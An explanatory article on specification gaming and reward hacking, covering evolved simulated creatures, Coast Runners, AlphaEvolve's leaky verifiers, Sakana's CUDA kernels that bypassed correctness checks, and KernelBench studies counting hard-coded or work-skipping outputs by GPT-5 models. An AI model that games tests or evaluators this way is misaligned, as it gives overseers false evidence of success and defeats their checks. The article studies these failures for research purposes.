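# Specification gaming and surprising solutions in narrow AI: flash crashes, shortcut classifiers and hacked circuit designs

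## Stated objectives, intended results and the gap between them

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post on AI company DeepMind's website. They give the example of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised that face to the required height without stacking the blocks.

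Since the 1990s, researchers have found a similar gap between the specification and the intended result in simulated creatures, artificially evolved circuits, image classifiers and, arguably, trading programs. The specification is everything the designers gave the system to satisfy: a score, a rule, or labelled examples together with the way they test it. The intended result is what the designers wanted, including requirements they never wrote down.

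### Narrow systems and how people instruct them

A narrow AI system does one job or a small family of related jobs. The practical test in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) is whether people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure the system to restore its performance after a small change in the context or the required behaviour. A narrow system can still be highly skilled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite a scheme that ranks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a "virtuoso" narrow system, a grade that requires skill at the 99th percentile. They find a simple division into narrow and general too crude, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports, and propose five levels of generality instead. The simple division is good enough for a program that sorts X-rays or sells futures contracts.

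People tell such systems what to do in three ways. A company building a cleaning robot, for example, can give it a score to maximise. A ceiling camera photographs the floor after each round, and the score rises as software counts fewer dirty-looking pixels. The company can also supply labelled examples to imitate, such as ten thousand photographs of floor that its staff have marked "dirty" or "clean", from which the robot learns where to stop and scrub. Or it can write a fixed rule, such as "drive in parallel lanes, and raise the fan speed whenever the dust sensor reading rises".

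A stated objective can fail to produce the intended result in several ways. A camera that checks for dirt cannot see under the rug. If the staff took all the "dirty" photographs in the evening, lamplight predicts the label as well as dirt does. A fan stirs up dust, which raises the sensor reading, which raises the fan speed.

The fixed rule involves no learning, and by some definitions it is not AI. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*, the guidelines exclude basic data processing and classical heuristic systems. A program that splits a large share order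 by a simple formula may therefore not count as AI in European law. Its instructions can still fail to match its owner's intentions, and explaining how doesn't require a theory of learning.

### How high scores win

Evolutionary algorithms borrow copying, variation and selection from biology. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers in the field, explains how they work. The programmer stores each candidate as a data structure, a "digital genome", which might specify how a simulated robot moves its legs. The computer tests every candidate in a population and scores it with a fitness function, the formula that decides which candidates reproduce. For a walking robot, a natural choice is the distance it covers before it falls. The computer copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards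 the rest, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations, without ever being given a description of walking. Some experiments have no fitness function and instead let digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, so that whatever copies itself successfully persists.

Supervised training starts from labelled examples. The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function L measures how far the model's answer for an input x is from the correct label y. Training looks for parameters that minimize the average loss over n examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is equivalent to maximizing a score. For each batch of examples, the computer works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point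 out that designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but the objective they specify is to make few mistakes on a given set of image–label pairs. Engineers usually check the result on examples they held back from training, but if those come from the same collection, the check won't reveal a misleading cue that runs through the whole collection.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards rather than by copying correct answers. It repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its aim is to maximize the total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less. Early on, the agent acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. It also leaves some room for untried actions, because an agent that settles too soon on the first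 rewarded action may never find a better one. A robot arm that happens to tip over a Lego block and receives a reward for it will tip blocks over more often afterwards.

These procedures have access to the intended result only through the score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, writes that simple learning algorithms came upon their high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident", and training then reinforced those behaviours because they scored well. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. It is therefore subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises it as a target.

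### What the definition covers

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly. In reinforcement learning, it includes the reward, any auxiliary rewards, and the training environment the designers chose. It therefore covers cases in which a simulated body exploits an error in the simulator's physics, even if the score itself was fine. The designers assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the physics was correct, and Krakovna and colleagues treat that false assumption as part of the specification. They add that the designers of a real traffic-routing system might likewise assume, without noticing, that the road network's software has no security holes.

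*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) keeps the idea but changes the wording. It counts an action as gaming if the action scores highly under an evaluation function and developers or users did not intend it. The paper notes that many people call this "reward hacking", though some reserve that term for what happens during reinforcement learning. The 2026 definition requires an evaluation function, while the 2020 definition requires only an objective that the system can satisfy literally. A fixed-rule program that does exactly what it was told, with bad results, therefore fits the 2020 definition more easily.

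One reader of Krakovna's blog, whose comment is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to stick to the letter anyway. The words do have that connotation, but the definition covers only behaviour and its results, not knowledge or motive. An evolved solution that scores well by falling over can therefore count as specification gaming even though it has no knowledge of what its designers intended.

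### Krakovna's list

The 2020 post drew on a list that its first author, Victoria Krakovna, had published in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She had merged examples from several collections, including the writer Gwern Branwen's web page, lists by Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and the anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues, who had chosen 32 stories from 90 submissions. The list began with 30 examples and had grown to around 60 by April 2020. Readers could submit more through a form, and Krakovna decided which ones fitted.

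A copy of the list, posted later as *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, 14 of which trace back to Lehman and colleagues. Each entry describes one case, whether a research group saw the behaviour once or in every run. The list is therefore good evidence that gaming occurs in many kinds of system, but not of how often it occurs, since nobody recorded the projects in which the score worked as planned. It also leans towards games, simulators and robots, and includes no market crashes or hospital classifiers.

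Krakovna's rule for inclusion was that the behaviours should be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Some entries barely meet this rule or fail it. In one, programmers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising their code, and their text-generating model then produced obscene text. Training did maximise the reward as coded, so the 2020 wording can be read to include this case, though most engineers would call it a bug.

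### Gaming, bugs, poor solutions and welcome surprises

If the cleaning robot with the ceiling camera learns to sweep dust under the rug, the camera detects no dirty pixels and the robot gets a perfect score, but the dust is still in the room. This is specification gaming, and sweeping dust under the rug is an exploit, meaning a particular way of scoring well that the designers would have ruled out had they thought of it.

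Suppose a programmer confuses metres with feet in the robot's map, and the robot stops a third of the way across the room. This is an ordinary bug. The rest of the floor stays dirty, the camera records it, and the robot scores badly. Training can also teach a robot to exploit a bug. Suppose the camera freezes on its last clean picture whenever something knocks the stand. This is only a bug as long as the robot never touches the stand, but once training has rewarded the robot for knocking the stand at the start of every round, the robot is gaming the specification. Lehman and colleagues put such stories in a category called "unintended debugging", separate from stories about a badly chosen fitness function. Krakovna and colleagues count both as specification gaming.

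A robot that misses the corners and leaves a fifth of the dirt in plain view has found a poor solution, and its mediocre score accurately reflects the state of the floor. Rudner and Toner have useful terms for how this differs from hiding dirt under the rug. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). The robot that misses corners falls short of the design specification. The robot that hides dirt under the rug fully meets the design specification but not the ideal one. More training may well help the first robot, but it will only make the second hide dirt faster.

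Some surprises please everyone. A cleaning robot might learn to begin each round at the front doormat, where most of the grit comes in, and so keep the whole flat cleaner than its designers had thought possible. Krakovna and colleagues cite Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Human experts had not expected the move, and it helped to win the game. Lehman and colleagues likewise have a category for results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations. The same process of search produces both these welcome results and unwanted ones, such as the Lego block that was flipped over instead of stacked.

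Whether a solution counts as gaming or ingenuity depends on what the designers intended, and their intentions can be vague. Suppose the robot learns to push the living-room door shut, which keeps the dog out. The floor looks clean and is clean. Whether this is clever or a cheat depends on whether the intended result included the dog's access to the living room, and quite possibly nobody had considered the dog. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and acknowledge that there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad.

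### Four questions for every case

Four questions bring most of this out when one meets a new story:

1. What did the designers specify?
2. What did they intend?
3. What did the system do?
4. How did anyone find out?

For the rug-sweeping robot the answers are a count of dirty pixels, a clean floor, dust under the rug, and somebody lifted the rug.

A later version of Krakovna's list has 69 entries and breaks most of them down into an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. It circulates under the mistaken heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which properly describes a system that learned from a correct specification but still pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The intended goals it lists may be unreliable, because retellings often supply an intention after the fact. For example, one entry describes a simulated body that learned to run by hopping and diving, and gives the intended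 goal as learning human-like running. If the project's organisers only wanted distance, the hopping was a success. The intended goal is best checked in the original paper or code.

How people discovered the gap gets the least attention, though it often determines how useful a story is. In the test suite from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), every small artificial world has both a reward and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures the behaviour the designers want. The experimenter can find the gap by comparing the two numbers. Real projects have no second number, so somebody has to examine what the system does. Rudner and Toner observe that crude exploits, such as a robot abusing a simulator bug, usually come to light long before deployment, while subtler ones may show only after a long time or at large scale. Their example is an Amazon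 tool that rated job applicants by their resemblance to people the company had already hired. The engineers took several months to notice that the tool was marking down résumés containing phrases like "women's chess club captain".

Sometimes nobody wrote down how the discovery happened. Lehman and colleagues made their collection because researchers had mostly passed such stories on by word of mouth, which leads to errors and losses. Krakovna's list helpfully gives a source for each entry. Many of these are papers, but others are informal. The source for the Roomba that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors on its back, is a tweet by its owner. The source for the image classifier that worked out labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive is a comment in an internet forum.

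## Loopholes in the score and errors in the simulator

The cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug exploits a loophole in its score, and the one that knocks the camera stand exploits an error in the equipment that computes the score. The company can fix the camera without changing the score, but it needs a new score to stop the robot from hiding dust under the rug, and that score may have its own loophole.

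Most of the well-documented early examples of score loopholes and simulator errors come from evolutionary algorithms, which test many candidates that no engineer would have thought of.

### Scores that measured the wrong thing

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. To get creatures that moved across land, he scored each one by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but according to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving.

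A rough calculation shows why taller creatures scored higher. If a rigid pole of height L tips over without its foot slipping, its midpoint moves L/2 sideways. Over ten seconds that gives an average speed of L/20 per second, so a creature twice as tall scores twice as much, even without a controller. Walking scores very little until several joints move in the right order. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation, before he began to reward motion, so that a fall no longer counted.

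Peter Krcah bred jumping creatures in a simulator and scored them in two ways. The first score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah then switched to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. A motionless tower gains nothing under this score, but some of the new creatures were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and as it turned over, the foot swung high into the air. Because the foot had started out lowest, its height counted as the jump.

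Lehman and colleagues do not mention a third score. One candidate, easy to think of after seeing the pole, is the height of whichever block is lowest *at that moment*. A toppling pole would score low because its head is near the ground by the time its foot is in the air.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the score limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

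A further experiment rewarded programs for output that came close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and because the test function gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, every other candidate got full marks too. This case doesn't fit neatly among the score loopholes, because closeness to a correct target is a sensible measure and the fault lay in the test program.

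Lehman and colleagues write that the researchers fixed all these problems by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours. For the sorting program, checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have been enough. The original testers probably left out this check because they wrote their tests with human programmers in mind, who wouldn't fix a sorting routine by making it return an empty list.

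The best-known example from reinforcement learning is an agent steering a boat in the racing game Coast Runners, which Amodei and Clark of OpenAI described in 2016. Krakovna and colleagues use it to explain reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for intermediate steps as well as for the final result. The agent was meant to finish the race as quickly as possible, and it received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

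Krakovna and colleagues add that shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every situation s and gives the agent a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. If Φ is the distance the boat has covered towards the finish, a circling boat then gains reward on the way out and loses the same amount on the way back. The green blocks, by contrast, gave a reward on every pass and never subtracted any. Krakovna and colleagues don't describe a repaired version of the race, but their diagnosis suggests rewarding progress in this way.

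Some fixes took several attempts. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He set up his system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminate it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving every organism in the test environment the same inputs, and that some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the test inputs to vary as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved that performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it copied faster than its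 rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the experiment itself and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

Only lineages that happened to respond to those inputs by stopping survived the filter. This did not require any organism to know that Ofria was testing it.

The collection has further cases of both kinds:

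| Experiment | Score or aim | Exploit | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that learn which objects are food (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune) | Reward for eating food, punishment for eating poison | Food and poison always alternated, so the networks ignored the objects and reversed their last result | The researchers randomised the order |
| Lens design (Gagné and colleagues) | Formal optical requirements | A design twice as good as earlier ones, with one lens over 20 metres thick | The account mentions no repair |
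| Underground rock layouts inferred from echoes (Schoenauer) | A standard geological measure of how waves align | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert rejected them |
| Soft robots (Cheney and colleagues) | Movement across the ground | Very small bodies made the simulator take coarse time steps, so the robots sank into the floor and the simulator pushed them out | The researchers raised the minimum size, increased damping and changed the time-step rule |
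| NERO, a video game with evolving robots | Getting around walls | A wiggle that carried the robots straight up the walls | The team closed the loophole, which came from a bug in the game engine |
| The Atari game Q*bert (University of Freiburg) | Game points | After a certain sequence of moves the first level never ended and points poured in | The record rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million |

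### Simulators and programs that got the answer wrong

Sims also tried to evolve swimmers, but there was a problem with the simulated water. A simulator calculates motion in small time steps. His first version used the Euler method, which assumes that the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step stay constant until the end. This works well for ordinary motion but badly for very fast motion.

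The Euler method adds energy to a simulated weight on a frictionless spring, where the energy should stay constant. Let h be the length of a time step and ω the frequency of the oscillation in radians per second. Each step replaces the position x by x + hv and the velocity v by v − hω²x. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by exactly 1 + h²ω². If hω is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1%, which is easy to miss. If the weight oscillates ten times faster, a hundred steps of the same length multiply the energy by about 2.7.

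Some of Sims's creatures, though more complicated than a spring, gained energy in the same general way. They twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code, which threw them into the air if they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After Sims patched these errors, the search produced many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

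In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for landing aircraft on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to it. A good solution stops the plane quickly without too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some candidates created a force so large that the computer could not store it. The number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does after 999,999, and a force of zero received a perfect score.

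Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers usually overflow to infinity. Rolling over to zero is typical of fixed-size whole numbers, so the exact fault is a little unclear. They do not say how Feldt repaired it. He concluded that engineers could usefully employ evolution to find bugs in software, and his papers on the idea became early works in search-based software engineering.

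Around the same time, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units could express extremely large coordinates. It won many games by immediately placing a mark very far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new mark, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. If a program stores every square, a mark a million squares away in both directions requires a grid of a trillion squares. Games won was a sensible score for a tournament, and the weakness was in the opponents' code. The strategy was an exploit if the class wanted a program that was good at tic-tac-toe, though a student who only wanted to win might not call it one.

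It can be hard to tell whether the score or the simulator is at fault. William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to buckyballs, which are shaped like footballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search used the energy it calculated as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. After the physicists patched the model, the next search violated a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

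Lehman and colleagues classify this as a badly specified fitness function, presumably because the energy model was the fitness function. It could equally count as a simulator error, since low energy was the right thing to look for and the model miscalculated it for arrangements that nobody had tested. The label matters less than what the experimenter has to do next. Experimenters can check a simulator against facts about carbon or aircraft, but they have to base a definition of "jumping" on what somebody intended.

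### What 32 anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues gathered their 90 submissions through a call to mailing lists in the field and made the contributors of the 32 chosen anecdotes co-authors. They sorted the stories into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. The last two mostly contain welcome results. For instance, one simulated six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground, which its makers thought impossible, and it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The stories appear under 27 headings, 11 of which belong to the first two categories.

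Like Krakovna's list, this collection leaves out projects in which the score worked as planned, so 11 out of 27 doesn't measure how often scores fail. The call asked for surprising stories, and the editors then picked the best of them. The collection also misses exploits that nobody noticed, and others may be missing because researchers often fix a bad score and forget about it. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. They say that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people. This is an informed impression about the share of surprises, not the share of experiments. They suggest a survey of researchers as a next step.

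The collection shows that competent people using quite different software run into such exploits, and the contributors gave their accounts under their own names.

How people noticed the problem also affects which cases get reported. Krcah saw a tenfold improvement and Feldt saw near-perfect landings within a few generations, and scores like these make people suspicious. If a quirk of the simulator had improved a creature's jump by only 10%, people would probably have thought it was just a slightly better jumper.

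### Language models that write the candidates

Newer search systems keep the evolutionary loop but use a large language model to write the variations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The language model receives some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions, and an evaluator, normally code supplied by the user, runs and scores each version. The language model is general-purpose, but the system as a whole has the narrow job of raising that score.

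Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). They also observed what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was the "leaky verifier", which checks a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the verifier checks only whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it falls to −1 halfway between them.

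Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, wrote about the same experience on his blog. In the copy on neonvagabond.xyz, *math discovery at scale*, he calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding exploits in the verification code and mentions degenerate solutions and overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions. Suppose a problem asks for points with certain distances equal, and the verifier accepts distances that agree to within a tiny tolerance. A search can then put the points almost on top of one another, so that all the distances are nearly zero and count as equal.

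However, a stricter verifier can make the search harder. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have used the number of touching cylinders as the score, but they got better and faster results from a continuous score based on distances, which gives credit for near misses. The score that guides the search and the score that certifies the final answer may therefore have to be separate pieces of code. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (March 2026), a paper by other AlphaEvolve users, gives the mathematician the job of designing tests "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" and of supplying the proofs afterwards.

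### The AI CUDA Engineer

The most public embarrassment of this kind involved kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and carry out one or a few operations, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch, a library for neural networks, comes with its own kernels, but programmers can write faster ones in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels automatically. The company said the system beat PyTorch in about 75% of cases, with speed-ups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

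Outsiders soon tried the kernels. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to a press report reproduced as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. The report also quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who found a subtle error in the code and said that the wildly different results of two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and exposed the flaw. Within days, Sakana said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

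Sakana had tested its kernels on KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks from Stanford. Speed and correctness were sensible things to measure, but the test program measured correctness wrongly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran the correct reference kernel first and the new kernel second, so the new kernel could pick up the reference's results. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a case in which the reference kernel leaves the right answer in a region of memory and the new kernel does nothing. The test then reads the new kernel's output from the same region, finds the right answer there, and records the new kernel as correct and almost instantaneous.

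Sakana's researchers returned to the problem later that year in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their new system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times after they removed nearly ninety tasks they considered contaminated. Their replacement test suite runs each kernel from several starting states and with several input configurations.

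The two "cheating" kernels that Lange and colleagues print in full both give the right answer. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. PyTorch's version in the benchmark carried out the full multiplication, zeros included. The new kernel only scaled each row, and ran 51 times faster. The other task includes softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. Here the list has only one entry, so the share is always 1. The remaining steps turn that 1 into another fixed number, and the kernel writes this constant whatever the input is. It ran about 124 times faster. Unlike the do-nothing kernel, both would be useful to someone who needed these exact calculations. They count as exploits only because the benchmark was meant to measure skill at writing fast kernels in general, and the researchers wanted speed-ups that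 carry over to real applications.

### Counting exploits

Kernel scores are easier to check than those of jumping creatures because physics limits how fast a kernel can run. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform about 990 trillion a second in its fastest relevant mode, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel with a shorter reported time is skipping work. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends this check, along with reading the code of any high scorer, because new exploits kept appearing after its team had patched the known ones.

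*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (March 2026) used the limit to search systematically for exploits. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, each made 40 attempts at 59 KernelBench problems under several set-ups. The researchers flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than the physical limit. A language model also read every kernel alongside an estimate of the work an honest one would have to do. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's geometric mean speed-up was 5.34 times without filtering and 2.85 times with these checks.

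Checking against the physical limit caught few of the exploits, because most of the offending kernels were fast but not impossibly fast. They had to be found by reading the code. Some skipped a step, some computed part of the answer and filled the rest with zeros, and others returned a stored result. This supports the suspicion that the famous anecdotes over-represent exploits with absurd scores.

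Unlike the anecdotes from Lehman and colleagues, the study also includes a count of all the attempts, so it can give rates. Each set-up allowed 2,360 attempts. The reviewing model flagged between 104 and 139 of GPT-5.2's attempts per set-up, or roughly 4 to 6%, for constant or hard-coded outputs. For GPT-5-mini, flags for gaming of every kind ranged from 3 to 50 per set-up. These figures depend on another language model's review of the code, and the attempts aren't independent, because once one contained an exploit, later attempts at the same problem tended to inherit it. The figures also come from a single benchmark with known loopholes.

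The same researchers applied their review to Sakana's published archive of about 30,000 kernels. They found an acceptable kernel for 52 of the 59 problems, with a typical speed-up of 1.13 times by Sakana's own timings. That is far below the headline figures, though individual operations may well have gained much more.

Another project, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, directly measures the gap between a proxy score and performance on realistic tasks. Its agents improve code against an easily computed proxy, while the researchers hold back the realistic tasks to get a second measurement that designers usually lack. The comparison covers thousands of runs with three leading models.

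Companies can still discover an exploit by noticing a score that looks too good. The AI company Poolside found that a model in training had gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, with no similar jump on other tests. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin trace the gain to the test files, which still contained the software's version history. Such a history can include the fix the model is supposed to write.

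When a language model is in the loop, researchers can ask it not to cheat, a repair that Sims and Krcah could not try. The March 2026 kernel study repeated its GPT-5-mini runs with explicit instructions against gaming. The number of flags fell from 9 to 1 in one set-up and from 35 to 19 in another, but rose from 3 to 11 in a third and from 50 to 95 in the fourth. The total rose from 97 to 126.

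## The evolved circuit that told two tones apart without a clock

Sims's swimmers exploited errors in simulated water. Intrinsic evolution avoids such errors by testing every candidate on real hardware instead of in a simulator. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes using this method to evolve a circuit that perfectly distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. But the circuit depended on physical effects that engineers normally design around, and Thompson didn't know how it worked.

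### A chip with changeable wiring

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose circuit can be changed after it leaves the factory by loading new bits into its memory. The bits set what each cell in a grid computes and which neighbours supply its inputs. Thompson's chip, a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell could combine two inputs by any logical rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1", or use one input to choose between two others. All the connections inside the chip run one way, so no arrangement of the cells can damage it, and Thompson could load random bits without checking them.

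A logic gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification. Its output voltage can take any value in a range, but most inputs quickly drive it to the top or bottom of that range, which engineers treat as 1 and 0. This works only if each gate has time to settle before its inputs change again. Designers usually ensure this with a clock, a regular signal that determines when the circuit passes results on. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that such rules also make a design portable. The manufacturer guarantees that the gates will settle in time within stated operating conditions, so a design that is correct as logic should work on any chip of the same type.

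Designers also divide a circuit into parts that barely affect one another, so they can work on one part at a time. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argue that an evolutionary algorithm needs neither clocks nor separate parts, because it only has to measure how well the whole circuit performs. Thompson therefore imposed no structure on his circuit and gave it no clock and no components outside the chip.

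The circuit had no clock, so it had to measure time using parts that were far too fast. A clock would have made the task trivial, since the circuit could have counted the ticks between one peak of the wave and the next. A 1 kHz square wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time, and a 10 kHz wave for 50. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by at most half a microsecond, a hundredth of the shorter pulse. A loop of cells can serve as a makeshift clock, but *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) reports that Thompson thought this would need far more than 100 cells, and that many people thought the task impossible.

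### The algorithm and the score

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, which allows about 10⁵⁴² strings. Thompson began with 50 random ones. In every generation, the computer copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. Ranking keeps the selection pressure the same however far ahead the best string is. The computer combined two parents with a probability of 0.7, cutting both at the same random point and joining the front of one to the back of the other. It then flipped an average of 2.7 random bits per offspring.

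That is a high mutation rate for a genetic algorithm, and it came partly from theory. Thompson and colleagues borrow a formula from molecular biology for the highest mutation rate per bit that a population can sustain, m = ln σ / l, where l is the length of the string and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the rest. Above this rate, mutation destroys good strings faster than selection can multiply them. With σ = 2, the limit is about 0.7 flips per string. But bits that have no effect on the circuit don't count towards l, so the practical limit is higher. Thompson settled on 2.7 flips per string after a little experimentation.

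To score a candidate, the computer reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency. It shuffled their order every time, so a circuit could not score well just by alternating, as the food-learning networks in the previous section did. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone t to give a reading iₜ. The fitness was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz tones) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz tones) |

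with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. The score therefore rewards a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, in either direction.

The constants imply that a copied 1 kHz tone gave a reading of about 30,731 and a copied 10 kHz tone about 30,528. A square wave is high half the time, so a steady +5 volts should give roughly twice as much, or about 61,000.

| Output of the circuit | Score with Thompson's constants | Score if both constants were 1 |
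|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 V | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +5 V | about 0.007 | 0 |
| Copy of the input | 0 | about 101 |
| +5 V for one tone, 0 V for the other | about 1 | about 30,600 |

(The axis of Thompson's own fitness graph runs to 2, so he may have plotted the scores on a different scale.)

The last column shows why Thompson needed the constants. A circuit that connects its input straight to its output is useless and should score zero, because both waves have the same average voltage. In practice, the integrator's readings for the two waves differed by about 0.7%. With both constants at 1, this circuit scored only a third of one per cent of the maximum, but that was more than a constant output could score, and the search got stuck there. Thompson closed this loophole, which was like those that Sims and Krcah found, by choosing constants that cancelled the difference.

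He had also tried a score that was based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. That failed because evolution needs a score that rises with very small improvements.

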